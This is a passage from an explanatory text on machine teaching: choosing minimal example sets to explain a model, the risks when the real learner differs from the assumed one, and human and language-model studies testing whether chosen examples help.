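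A set's score can limit how far it is from the best possible set, however the program found it. A probability can't exceed 1, so if a set leads the learner to the right answer with a probability of 0.8, no other set can improve on it by more than 0.2. Likewise, a set of five examples with a fidelity loss of 2% is within two percentage points of the best possible set of five. This is often all a designer needs to know, but it doesn't show whether three examples would have done just as well.

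To settle that question, the program needs a lower bound on the number of examples. It can get one from an easier version of the problem, in which it may construct inputs instead of choosing them from the pool. The smallest constructed set is never larger than the smallest set of real inputs, because the program could also construct the real ones. For the support vector machine with a target weight of 3 and λ = 0.5, Liu and Zhu's formula shows that at least five examples of any kind are needed. If a local search finds a set of six in the pool, that set is at most one example too large. Nobody has such a formula for most neural networks, and a gradient search can't replace it because the search may miss the smallest constructed set.

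When the teaching set is small, Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the problem to an existing integer programming solver. A heuristic such as a quick local search also helps here, because it finds a good set that lets the solver discard more branches from the start.

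## What if the learner is not the one the search assumed?

Every search so far, exact or heuristic, runs a learner model L, so a set proved optimal is proved optimal only for L. Someone who infers rules differently may learn the wrong rule from that set. This is especially likely with small sets, because the search leaves out every example that L can do without, including those that would correct a different learner.

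A small difference between the assumed learner and the actual reader can remove the benefit of the optimal set, as the two-bit rule "A and B" shows. For a learner that tries six simpler rules before the target, the optimal set is (11, yes), (10, no), (01, no). Suppose a reader tries the rules in the same order, except that "A equals B" comes just before "A and B". "A equals B" fits all three examples, so the reader stops there and predicts yes for 00, where the model outputs no. Their fidelity is 75%, the same as with no examples, when they would have assumed False.

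Most changes to the order don't affect the explanation, because the examples rule out all six rules ahead of the target, and of the nine behind it, only "A equals B" fits the examples. Many more rules fit in larger problems. With ten yes/no features, eleven examples leave 2¹⁰¹³ possible rules, and the explanation works only if the reader ranks the target ahead of all the others.

People do settle on simpler rules than the intended one. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searches for programs that reproduce people's answers to grid puzzles. The programs it finds are simpler than the correct programs they were adapted from. In one puzzle, the correct rule tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and keeps the one that fits the surrounding cells. Programs that always mirror the pattern, or always turn it by 180 degrees, reproduce two of the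 wrong answers.

### Teaching without knowing the hypothesis class

Dasgupta and colleagues study a teacher who does not know which hypotheses the learner considers or how it represents the inputs. They assume only that the learner is consistent with the examples and that the target is among its hypotheses.

They first show how badly a teacher can do without any feedback. In one of their constructions, each input has several features and the learner applies a threshold to just one of them, but the teacher doesn't know which. With three features, the pool looks like this:

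| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| c | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| d | −1 | −2 | −3 | no |
| e | −2 | −1 | −3 | no |
| f | −2 | −3 | −1 | no |

A learner that looks only at feature 2 needs two examples, b and e, because these are closest to the boundary at zero. If the teacher leaves out b, this learner may put its threshold at 1.5 and answer no for b. For the same reason, a learner that looks only at feature 1 needs a and d, and one that looks only at feature 3 needs c and f. A teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses must therefore show all six.

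The same thing can happen when the teacher knows how the learner represents the inputs. For example, suppose the rule is "always yes" on the integers 1 to 10. A learner who suspects one exception from 1 to 5 needs those five examples, and a learner who suspects one from 6 to 10 needs the other five. A teacher who doesn't know which learner it has must show all ten. In general, if there are k possible hypothesis classes and each has a teaching set of t examples, the teacher may need k times t examples.

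This is why, in the worst case, such a teacher can do no better than random examples. When there are too many possible inputs to list, Dasgupta and colleagues use a random sample as the pool, just large enough that any hypothesis in the class that is right on the whole sample is also right on nearly all new inputs. A teacher who has to show the whole pool is then only giving the learner a random sample. A designer who can narrow down the possible learners may do much better.

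### Teaching by quizzing the learner

A teacher who can question the learner does not need to know the learner's hypotheses. Dasgupta and colleagues adapt an algorithm for set cover problems in which the elements to cover appear one at a time. Let m be the number of inputs in the pool, N an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, and δ the chance of failure the teacher accepts.

1. The teacher gives each input a weight of 1/m and a random limit, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/ln(N/δ).
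2. It quizzes the learner on the whole pool and lists the inputs on which the learner disagrees with the target model. If there are none, it stops.
3. If the weights on the list add up to less than 1, it doubles them all, and keeps doubling until they add up to at least 1.
4. It shows the learner each listed input whose weight has now passed its limit, with the model's label.
5. The learner forms a new hypothesis that fits every example so far, and the teacher returns to step 2.

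For the threshold rule "yes for 6 and above" on the ten integers, with N = 11 and δ = 10%, a learner that starts by answering no to everything is wrong on 6 to 10. Their weights of 0.1 add up to 0.5, so the teacher doubles them once, to 0.2. Each of the five then has a 61% chance of having passed its limit, so the teacher shows about three of them.

Say these are 7, 8 and 10, and the learner switches to "7 and above". It now gets only 6 wrong. The teacher doubles the weight of 6 three times, from 0.2 to 1.6, which gives it a 99.9% chance of passing the limit and becoming an example. The teacher has found an input next to the boundary without knowing that the learner uses a threshold.

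If the smallest teaching set has t examples, the expected number that the teacher shows is at most

$$\big(1 + t \log_2(2m)\big) \cdot \ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The proof tracks the weights of the t examples in that smallest set. Any wrong hypothesis must be wrong on at least one of them, since otherwise the set wouldn't rule it out. So every doubling step doubles at least one of these t weights. Each weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2m) times, and there can be at most t log₂(2m) doubling steps in total. Each step adds less than 1 to the total weight of the pool, and each unit of added weight produces at most ln(N/δ) examples on average.

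For thresholds on a pool of a million inputs, with δ = 10%, the formula gives about 690 examples. That is a tiny part of the pool, but a teacher who knew the learner would need only two. For the ten integers, the formula gives 45, which is more than the pool contains, so it guarantees nothing there.

The quizzes burden the learner more than the examples do. With 1,000 inputs and t = 2, the bound allows about 22 quizzes of 1,000 questions each. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider the algorithm better suited to machines than to people.

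If the learner can report when it is unsure, the teacher needs to ask it only one question per input. The teacher goes through the pool in random order and shows an example whenever the learner's remaining hypotheses disagree about the answer. For thresholds on 1,000 inputs with the boundary in the middle, this takes about 14 examples on average, because the learner is unsure only about inputs closer to the boundary than any it has seen on that side.

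No method can skip part of the pool without assuming something about the learner. The learner's only alternative to the target might be a rule that differs from it on a single input. A teacher who neither showed that input nor asked about it would never find out which of the two rules the learner had adopted.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm by using it to shrink training sets. For 4,000 points in two interlocking crescents, a support vector machine trained on all the data relied on 123 of them, its support vectors. The algorithm found a teaching set of 19 points in five batches, and the first two points brought accuracy above 75%. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, it selected 4,445 images, compared with 32,320 support vectors. It stopped once accuracy was within 0.01 of the fully trained learner's, so the match was approximate. Nobody knows how small the optimal sets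 are. The learners were all machines, and a set of thousands of digits would not be useful to a person as an explanation.

### One learner's teaching sets, shown to others

In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the learner has a different simplicity preference from the one the search assumed. They took eight programs from the P3 teaching book, each one to eight instructions long. The teaching sets had one to three examples and were optimal for a learner that picks the shortest P3 program.

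They gave these sets to 30 volunteers, to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and to two systems that write programs from examples, MagicHaskeller and Louise. Each learner predicted the outputs for five new inputs per program. It answered again after seeing two extra examples, and again after seeing three more. The table averages the results over four levels of difficulty and leaves out test inputs whose correct output is blank.

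| Learner | Teaching set only | With 2 extra examples | With 5 extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Louise | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| MagicHaskeller | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The assumed learner would have scored 100% in the first column. The simplest program, `o`, suggests why the other learners didn't. It prints the first character of its input, and its teaching set is the single example 0 → 0. A person could just as well conclude from this example that the program copies its input. Copying takes a longer program in P3, but in English it is at least as simple as "print the first character". The first two extra examples, 111001 → 1 and 110101 → 1, rule out copying.

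Jaimovitch-López and colleagues conclude that the minimal set is rarely sufficient, because no learner's preferences matched the P3 order perfectly. They tested GPT-3 on 125 programs, comparing teaching sets with random sets of the same size. For the five simplest programs, GPT-3 scored 33% with teaching sets and 18% with random ones. Averaged over the four levels of difficulty, the scores were only 17% and 15%. When the same five examples were added to both kinds of set, GPT-3 scored 40% with teaching sets and 45% with random ones. Random examples did unusually well on the hardest programs, partly because their outputs often matched those in the test. Even so, most of the benefit of careful selection disappeared when the learner's order was different.

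GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now mainly of historical interest, and we can infer little about current models from their scores. The excerpted results in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) are for GPT-4, which was given examples of a Boolean function that fitted both a simple rule and a more complex one. It used the simple rule to make predictions, and used the complex one only when no simpler rule fitted the examples.

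Language models' preference for simple hypotheses is less reliable in harder problems. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on invented worlds with some facts missing. The models had to propose hypotheses that explained a list of observations. For example, "all rodents are mammals" is simpler than separate hypotheses about rats and squirrels. Every model was more than 80% accurate in the simplest kind of world with one missing fact. As the worlds became more complex, the models often gave hypotheses that explained all the observations but weren't the simplest. It would therefore be safer for a teacher to rely on this preference with simple rules than with complicated ones.

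### Searching with the real learner

When the learner is a program, the search can query it directly and needs no model of it. Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, did this with six models that accept both images and text. Here the models are the learners, and the target is an everyday object such as a cat or a house. The search looks for the simplest drawing from which a model still recognises the object:

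$$\min_{S}\ |S| \quad \text{subject to } L(S) = c \text{ in at least 25 of 50 trials},$$

where S is a drawing of the object c and |S| is the number of straight segments in it.

The drawings came from *Quick, Draw!*, a collection of over 50 million sketches that people made in an online game. Freitas and colleagues chose 20 objects and about 50 drawings of each. They simplified every drawing step by step with the RDP algorithm, until each pen stroke was a single straight segment. Each model received the results both as images and as lists of coordinates in TikZ, a language for describing drawings in text. A first round of 21,896 prompts identified the drawings that a model could recognise, and the 50 trials then tested whether it recognised them consistently.

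Each of the 20 objects was recognisable to at least one model when shown as an image, but only 12 were when given as coordinates. The simplest successful drawings averaged 6.7 segments as images and 11.5 as coordinates. The best explanation therefore depends on the format, even when the learner and the information are the same.

Freitas and colleagues also asked whether objects that need few segments in one format need few in the other. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It also gives the correlation between the models' accuracy in the two formats on all 20 objects.

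| Model | Objects ranked | Rank correlation | Accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pixtral Large | 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

They conclude that the order tends to carry over and that some objects may be inherently simpler. The two perfect rank correlations are weak evidence, because one covers only two objects and the other three, and two objects would come out in the same order by chance half the time. The accuracy correlations are better evidence because they cover all the objects and are all positive.

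A small number of segments can also reflect what a model guesses when it is unsure. The models often answered "house" when the drawing showed something else. The correlation between how often they wrongly named an object and how common its name is in books was 0.91 with coordinates and 0.43 with images. A few lines may therefore be enough for "house" because the model was already likely to give that answer. Freitas and colleagues adjusted the segment counts for word frequency, and the agreement between formats stayed about the same.

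Searching with the real learner removes the risk of modelling the learner wrongly, but the test results depend partly on chance. Suppose a model truly recognises a certain drawing 40% of the time. The drawing has about a 10% chance of passing a test that requires 25 correct answers out of 50, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of twenty such drawings will pass. Since the search keeps the smallest drawing that passes, it favours drawings that passed by chance. Testing the chosen drawing again with 50 new trials would reveal most of these cases. The result is also the smallest only among the 50 or so drawings of each object and their simplifications, which RDP produces without ever removing a whole stroke.

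### The price of allowing for other learners

One precaution is to show more examples than the assumed learner needs. In the two-bit case, adding (00, no) is enough to teach "A and B" to every learner that picks a consistent rule, whatever its order. In larger problems the extra examples can't rule out every wrong rule, so they should target the ones a reader is most likely to mistakenly prefer.

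Requiring at least two examples that rule out each rival protects a reader who overlooks an example. It doesn't help a reader whose order differs from the assumed one, because the list of rivals still comes from the assumed order. The requirement may also be impossible to meet, as it is for "A and B", where some rivals can be ruled out by only one input.

Extra examples take effort to read, and they make some learners worse. In *Think Big, Teach Small*, five extra examples raised people's accuracy from 20% to 50%, but the sets grew from at most three examples to as many as eight. In a counting task in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), sixteen examples raised the larger Qwen3.5 model's score from 50 to 80 but lowered the smallest one's from 59 to 17. Scores varied widely between runs, but several other small models also scored lower with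 the examples.

A designer who can list the plausible learners L₁ to Lₖ can require the set to work for all of them:

$$\min_S\ \delta(S) \quad \text{subject to } L_i(S) = f \ \text{ for every } i.$$

If each learner picks the first consistent rule in its own order, combining their separate teaching sets always teaches all of them, although a smaller set may be enough. In the two-bit case, the two orders together need all four inputs.

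The alternative is to minimise the average loss, weighted by how common each learner is. Suppose 90% of readers have the assumed order and 10% put "A equals B" first. The three-example set then has an average loss of 2.5%, and the fourth example is worth adding only if the weight w on the loss exceeds 40. Below that, minimising the average leaves one reader in ten with the wrong rule. If the designer uses the worst-off reader's loss instead, three examples are never optimal. The empty set is optimal up to w = 16, and all four examples are optimal above it.

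The teacher can keep the set short by finding out which kind of learner the reader is. After the three examples, the teacher could ask what the model outputs for 00. Readers who answer "no" have understood the model, so only the one reader in ten who answers "yes" needs the fourth example.

In more complicated cases the teacher has to decide what to ask. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, solve a closely related problem, in which a program has to work out the rule that a user has in mind. A language model proposes candidate rules, written as Python programs, and provides their initial probabilities. The method groups together the candidates that agree on a sample of inputs. It then asks about the input whose answer it expects to be most informative, discards the candidates that give a different answer, and stops when one group has more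 than half of the remaining probability. If the correct group starts with probability p (at most 1/2) and every answer provides at least γ bits of information, the number of questions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

Identifying one of sixteen equally likely rules takes four questions if each answer gives one bit. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden programs, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model that chose its own questions, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

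A teacher could use the same procedure to identify the rule a reader believes, and then choose examples to correct it. This takes far fewer questions than quizzing the reader on the whole pool, but only because it starts with assumptions about which rules are likely. According to *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020), a teacher benefits much more from a good estimate of the learning rate, which is how strongly the learner responds to each example, than from a good estimate of what the learner knew at the start.

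The initial probabilities can still mislead the teacher. Chan and Cotterell prove that their method returns a wrong group exactly when that group started with a higher probability than the correct one and fits every answer. In the two-bit case, a teacher who initially thinks "A and B" is more likely than "A equals B", and never asks about 00, will wrongly conclude that a reader who believes "A equals B" has understood the model. Chan and Cotterell also find that the language model's poorly calibrated probabilities limit the method's accuracy.

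## Do the chosen examples help people understand the model?

Researchers can judge a set of examples without a learner model by showing it to people and checking what they believe or predict afterwards. A fair test of the search compares its chosen examples with the same number of random or typical ones, because any examples might help people do better than they would with none. The test should also use inputs that people haven't seen, because otherwise they could pass by remembering the answers.

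### Rules about letters

In the University of Bergen's 2023 study, people looked at labelled letter images and tried to work out the neural network's yes/no rule. They did better with the selected images than with random ones. The study also examined the effect of telling people which letters matter, which leaves them far fewer rules to consider.

The study's notes report t-tests between three groups of participants.

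| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| I and II | 0.0297 |
| I and III | 0.0013 |
| II and III | 0.0747 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups really performed the same on average. At the usual threshold of 0.05, group I differs from both of the others. But making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction lowers the threshold to a third of 0.05, about 0.017. Only the difference between groups I and III has a p-value below that. The result for II and III doesn't show that these groups did equally well, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The p-values also don't measure how large the differences were, which a designer needs to know to decide whether the search is worthwhile.

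Random examples can also be a weak baseline. For the rule "A and B" on two letters, only one input in four gets a "yes". Three inputs drawn independently are all "no" 42% of the time, and someone who sees only those has no reason to look for a rule. Anyone choosing examples by hand would include at least one "yes". Beating a typical "yes" shown with a typical "no" would therefore be stronger evidence that the search helps than beating a random draw.

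Another reason the letter rules are a favourable case is that learners can put them into a few words, such as "A and B". An ordinary image classifier follows no rule that short.

### Predicting an image classifier

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* tested how well 631 people could predict the choices of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Each participant saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two categories the network had chosen for each one, without ever learning whether the prediction was right. The researchers deliberately included twice as many photographs that the network had misclassified as ones it had classified correctly. Each participant did one of 15 versions of the task, which differed in whether they showed the category names, example images, and saliency maps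 (overlays that highlight the pixels that mattered most).

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. People who got helpful examples and saliency maps predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the mistakes. So the explanations made people expect more mistakes, including some that the classifier didn't make.

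Overall fidelity rose from 50% to 55%, but that gain depends on the unusual mixture of photographs. The table shows overall fidelity for other mixtures, calculated from the same two rates.

| Share of photographs the classifier gets right | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the experiment) | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% |

If people kept predicting at these rates, the explanations would improve overall fidelity only for a classifier that is wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still be worth showing for a more accurate classifier, because failing to foresee a mistake may do more harm than expecting one that doesn't happen. But then the designer has to count the two kinds of error separately, as with the averaged loss for rare outputs.

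The example images probably contributed little to the gain. People who saw them did about as well as people who didn't, both when the classifier was right (p = 0.11) and when it was wrong (p = 0.49). The saliency maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers.

Among people who saw examples, helpful sets led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right (p < 0.0001), though not clearly when it was wrong (p = 0.08). The researchers spread the "random" sets evenly over the whole range of predicted helpfulness, so they included some that the learner model predicted would mislead people. These would pull the random group's scores down, which explains how helpful examples can beat random ones while examples in general do no better than none. The comparison shows that bad examples are worse than good ones, but it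 is weaker evidence of how much a search gains over picking a few ordinary photographs.

The learner model was a version of ResNet-50 itself, with a different final layer. Its estimate of how well a set would work predicted people's fidelity when the classifier was right, but not when the classifier was wrong (p = 0.89). One possible reason is that the learner model processed photographs in almost the same way as the classifier, so a few examples could lead it to the same mistake, while a person who can see a barn would need much stronger evidence to predict "flagpole".

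Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right, such as two similar breeds of terrier. The researchers suggest that the images gave people a working idea of categories they didn't know. If so, people were partly learning about dogs rather than the classifier. Someone who learns to tell a Norwich terrier from a Border terrier will be better at predicting an accurate classifier's answers without knowing anything new about how it works.

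The experiment also doesn't test whether people can generalise from a small set of examples. Each photograph came with its own four examples, chosen to explain the model's answer for that photograph. Participants therefore didn't have to apply what they had learned from one photograph to the next, and they could see several hundred example images over the session.

In a second study, people chose between sets of examples. They had a small but reliable preference for helpful sets over random ones, and a much stronger preference over misleading ones. This result is encouraging for designers, but people can like an explanation without getting better at predicting the model.

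The effect of the full explanation varied a lot from person to person. *I-CEE* criticises this line of work for using the same learner model for every user, whatever their expertise or way of reasoning. The terrier case supports that criticism, because a dog breeder needs different examples from someone who has never owned a dog.

### Learning when to rely on a model

Someone who works alongside a model may only need to know which questions to leave to it, rather than predict its every answer. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag choose examples that teach people which questions those are.

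Their assumed learner remembers each example along with a lesson, either "rely on the AI" or "answer it yourself". When a new question is similar enough to a remembered example, the learner follows that lesson, and otherwise falls back on its initial habit. "Similar enough" means within a certain distance, and each example has its own. A program therefore has to choose distances as well as examples:

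1. For every question in the pool, it works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the correct lesson for that question.
2. For each possible example and distance, it calculates how much the joint error of person and AI would fall if the learner applied the example's lesson to everything within that distance.
3. It discards any pair for which the questions within that distance don't share the same lesson. (A looser version allows some exceptions.)
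4. It adds the pair that reduces the error most, and repeats until it has enough examples.

With the strict form of step 3, the reduction in error is submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies to the assumed learner.

The distance exists only in the learner's mind, so the teacher has to convey it. Participants first answered the example question themselves. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two more questions, one where the lesson held and one where it didn't, and ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote the lesson in their own words, for instance that the AI is bad at flowers.

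The experiment used questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics and always wrong on the others. Mozannar and colleagues assigned 150 crowd workers to three groups of 50. One group studied nine chosen examples. A second studied 18 examples selected with LIME, a method that scores the importance of individual words. The third had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 new questions, and the AI was right on seven of them. The scores measure how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

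| Score on | Chosen examples | LIME examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The chosen examples made people better at recognising questions they could answer themselves. But they also relied on the AI more often when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The comparison favoured the untaught group, because they could see the AI's answers. Mozannar and colleagues also suspect that some untaught workers pressed the "use the AI" button simply because they agreed with the answer and it saved them effort, which would raise their score on those questions.

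People who drew the right lessons did better on the test. Without looking at the test scores, the researchers read each worker's lessons and judged that 25 of the 50 workers had correctly identified the topics. These 25 scored 62.8 overall and the other 25 scored 53.5, a significant difference (p = 0.01). Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians.

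This pattern could mean that the examples work for anyone who understands them, but it would also appear if the teaching had no effect and the written lessons merely separated careful workers from careless ones. One half would then score above the untaught average of 57.6, the other half below it, and the average of the whole group would stay the same, which is roughly what happened. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how well each worker answered questions before the teaching.

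The comparison with LIME is cleaner in one respect, since both groups were taught. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons, compared with 25 of 50 in the other group (p = 0.02). However, the LIME group didn't get the contrasting questions or the lists of typical words. Either could explain the difference, even if the choice of examples had no effect.

Simulations suggest that the chosen examples didn't achieve more partly because the program had almost no information about the people it was teaching. In one setting, a simulated person without teaching fell 16.7 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. Thirty examples reduced this to 6.4 points if the program had information about where the person tended to make mistakes and when they initially relied on the AI. Without the information about mistakes, the shortfall was 13.5 points, so most of the benefit was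 lost. In the experiment with people, the program had neither kind of information.

All the test questions were new, which addresses the worry that people merely memorise a small set of examples. However, most questions came from topics that the examples covered, and participants could look at their own notes during the test. For the two topics that no example covered, people scored lower on questions they left to the AI (43 compared with 51), as one would expect if they were guessing. There were too few such questions for this difference to mean much.

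Mozannar and colleagues first analysed a real model, one of the best available for these questions, but found only a few small regions where it tended to fail. This would have made it hard to check whether people had learned the right lesson, so they simulated an AI whose mistakes followed topics. The simulation makes the experiment clear, but it removes a difficulty that any real explanation will face, because no short list of examples can tell a user where to expect mistakes if they are scattered.

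### Do people teach with the smallest set?

People have long taught one another with examples, so their habits might show what works. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked how well people naturally teach machines and whether instructions could improve their teaching. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) summarises such studies, which found that people often give machines more examples than necessary and tend to start with extreme cases instead of those near the boundary.

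*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compares several machine-learning objectives with the examples people choose when teaching others. No single objective fitted those choices well. People balanced two aims, choosing examples that represent a category and choosing examples that differ from one another, and the balance shifted with how many examples they were allowed to show. For the ten integers with a threshold at 6, someone with those aims would favour something like 3 and 8 over the teaching set 5 and 6.

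*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fixed the number of examples at one, so teachers could only improve the example itself. For each of 18 imaginary villages, the 151 teachers saw three short patterns, or motifs, and had to make a single necklace containing all three, using ten beads in two colours. A learner would later try to recover the motifs from the necklace, and teachers could earn a bonus if the learners did well.

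Suppose the motifs are 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first contains seven different sequences of two or three beads and the second contains nine, so the first leaves the learner with fewer wrong motifs to consider.

Ham and colleagues compared the teachers with two models. One picks at random from all the necklaces that contain the motifs. The other uses Bayesian teaching, which favours necklaces that make the learner more likely to believe in the right motifs. To measure simplicity, they estimated the length of the shortest computer program that would print the necklace, which is shorter for regular patterns.

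The teachers' necklaces were simpler than the Bayesian model's, which were in turn simpler than the random model's. The Bayesian model had no built-in preference for simplicity, but its necklaces came out simpler than random ones because regular necklaces tend to have fewer interpretations. A model that favoured simplicity but took no account of the learner fitted the teachers' choices worse than the Bayesian model did, so a preference for simplicity alone doesn't explain those choices.

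For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, the Bayesian model favoured the necklace 1000000101. People were more likely to make 0010010100, which reads from left to right as 00, 100, 101 and then two spare beads. They apparently expected the learner to read the motifs in that order. Adding this expectation to the Bayesian model gave the best fit of all the models tested.

A second experiment tested whether these choices helped. Each of 295 learners saw 18 necklaces, six from human teachers and six from each of the two models, without knowing which was which. They named the three motifs and then made two new necklaces.

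Learners named the most motifs after seeing a human teacher's necklace, fewer after the Bayesian model's and fewest after the random model's. The optimised examples therefore beat random ones of equal length when tested on real people. When learners made new necklaces, they did better after human examples than after random ones, but the Bayesian model's examples gave no significant advantage (p = 0.28). Examples that improve what people can report therefore don't necessarily help them apply it to something new.

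After seeing one necklace, learners recovered about one motif out of three on average, slightly fewer than a simulated learner that reasons perfectly from the same necklace. In 30% of trials, they named motifs that didn't fit the necklace. Machine teaching usually assumes that learners never accept a hypothesis that the examples contradict. That assumption failed in these trials even though the task had only ten beads, but some people may not have been paying attention.

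### Examples that only look sufficient

Hocquette and colleagues studied the reverse problem, whether people give a machine enough examples to learn a program. They recruited 39 participants, 25 of them with a background in computer science. Each participant read descriptions of six simple operations on lists, such as returning the last element or the largest one, and gave up to ten examples of each. The researchers asked them to give as few as they thought a computer would need.

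The researchers then trained five program-learning systems on each person's examples and recorded the accuracy of whichever system did best. They compared this with the accuracy achieved using random examples and a "gold standard" set, written by a researcher who knew how the systems worked. The gold standard led to perfect accuracy on all six operations, but the participants' examples often didn't. When the operation was checking whether a list is sorted, none of the 14 people without a computing background and only three of the 25 with one gave examples that taught it perfectly.

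The participants failed despite giving more examples than the gold standard. For finding the largest element, they gave between six and seven on average, while the gold standard had three. But their lists were much shorter. At least three-quarters of them had fewer than seven elements, while the gold-standard lists had 0, 12 and 14.

Length matters because too many programs fit short lists. One participant taught "return the last element" with two lists of four numbers, and a system learned "return the fourth element". The gold standard used a single list of six. "Return the sixth element" would also fit that list, but it takes a longer program than "return the last element", so the system chose the right one. The gold standard used half as many examples as the participant, but only a quarter fewer numbers.

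It would be wrong to conclude that the participants were bad teachers in general. One of them taught "sorted" with these four examples:

| List | Sorted? |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |

A system learned from the examples that a list is sorted if its second element is at least as large as its first, a rule that fits all of them. Most people who saw this table would probably think of "sorted" first, so the set might teach a person well. The participant seems to have relied on a preference that people share but the machine lacked. In *Think Big, Teach Small*, the mismatch was reversed.

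A background in computer science made no significant difference to the results for any of the operations. Hocquette and colleagues suggest that knowing the learner's algorithm may matter more than knowing the subject, although only one person wrote the gold standard. Some participants misunderstood the task. Removing their incorrect examples improved the results but didn't make them perfect.

Random examples taught the systems at least as well as the participants' examples did. With only the first two examples, the participants' sets were significantly worse than random lists of up to 100 numbers, and the sets from participants with a computing background were also worse than random lists of about the same length. Long random lists work because they are unlikely to fit a wrong program by accident. But a list of 50 random numbers would be tiring to read, so the best examples for these systems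 would make poor explanations.

### Fewer examples or easier ones?

*Think Big, Teach Small* provides the most direct evidence on the size of the set. In it, five examples beyond the minimal set raised people's accuracy by 30 percentage points. If complexity in the softened objective is the number of examples, the larger set is better whenever the weight w is above about 17. Many designers would accept five more examples for that gain, even though both the search and the objective were meant to keep sets small.

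In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, nine chosen examples taught more people than 18 LIME examples did. But the groups also got different help with each example, so the smaller number of examples may have had nothing to do with the result.

That help takes time. Mozannar and colleagues planned 20 minutes for sessions with teaching and 10 for those without, or roughly one extra minute for each of the nine examples participants worked through. Looking at four photographs takes a few seconds. Under an objective that counts examples, nine worked examples are only slightly more demanding than eight photographs, even though they take much longer.

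Ham and colleagues found evidence that an example's content matters even when the number and length of examples are fixed. Learners named more motifs and made better necklaces when the example was simpler. The researchers didn't assign simplicity at random, so part of the effect may come from other features of the simpler necklaces, such as having the motifs in reading order. Even so, the result suggests that a search for explanations should put some effort into finding the most readable set of a given size, rather than stopping at the first set that is small enough.

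For some models, the clearest example may not exist in the data. *What Makes a Good Example?* raises the possibility of constructing examples for people, as dataset distillation does for neural networks, while keeping them realistic. It is not yet known whether people would learn more from these than from real examples. A constructed image could leave out distracting detail, but it could also make the model's behaviour look more orderly than it is on real photographs.
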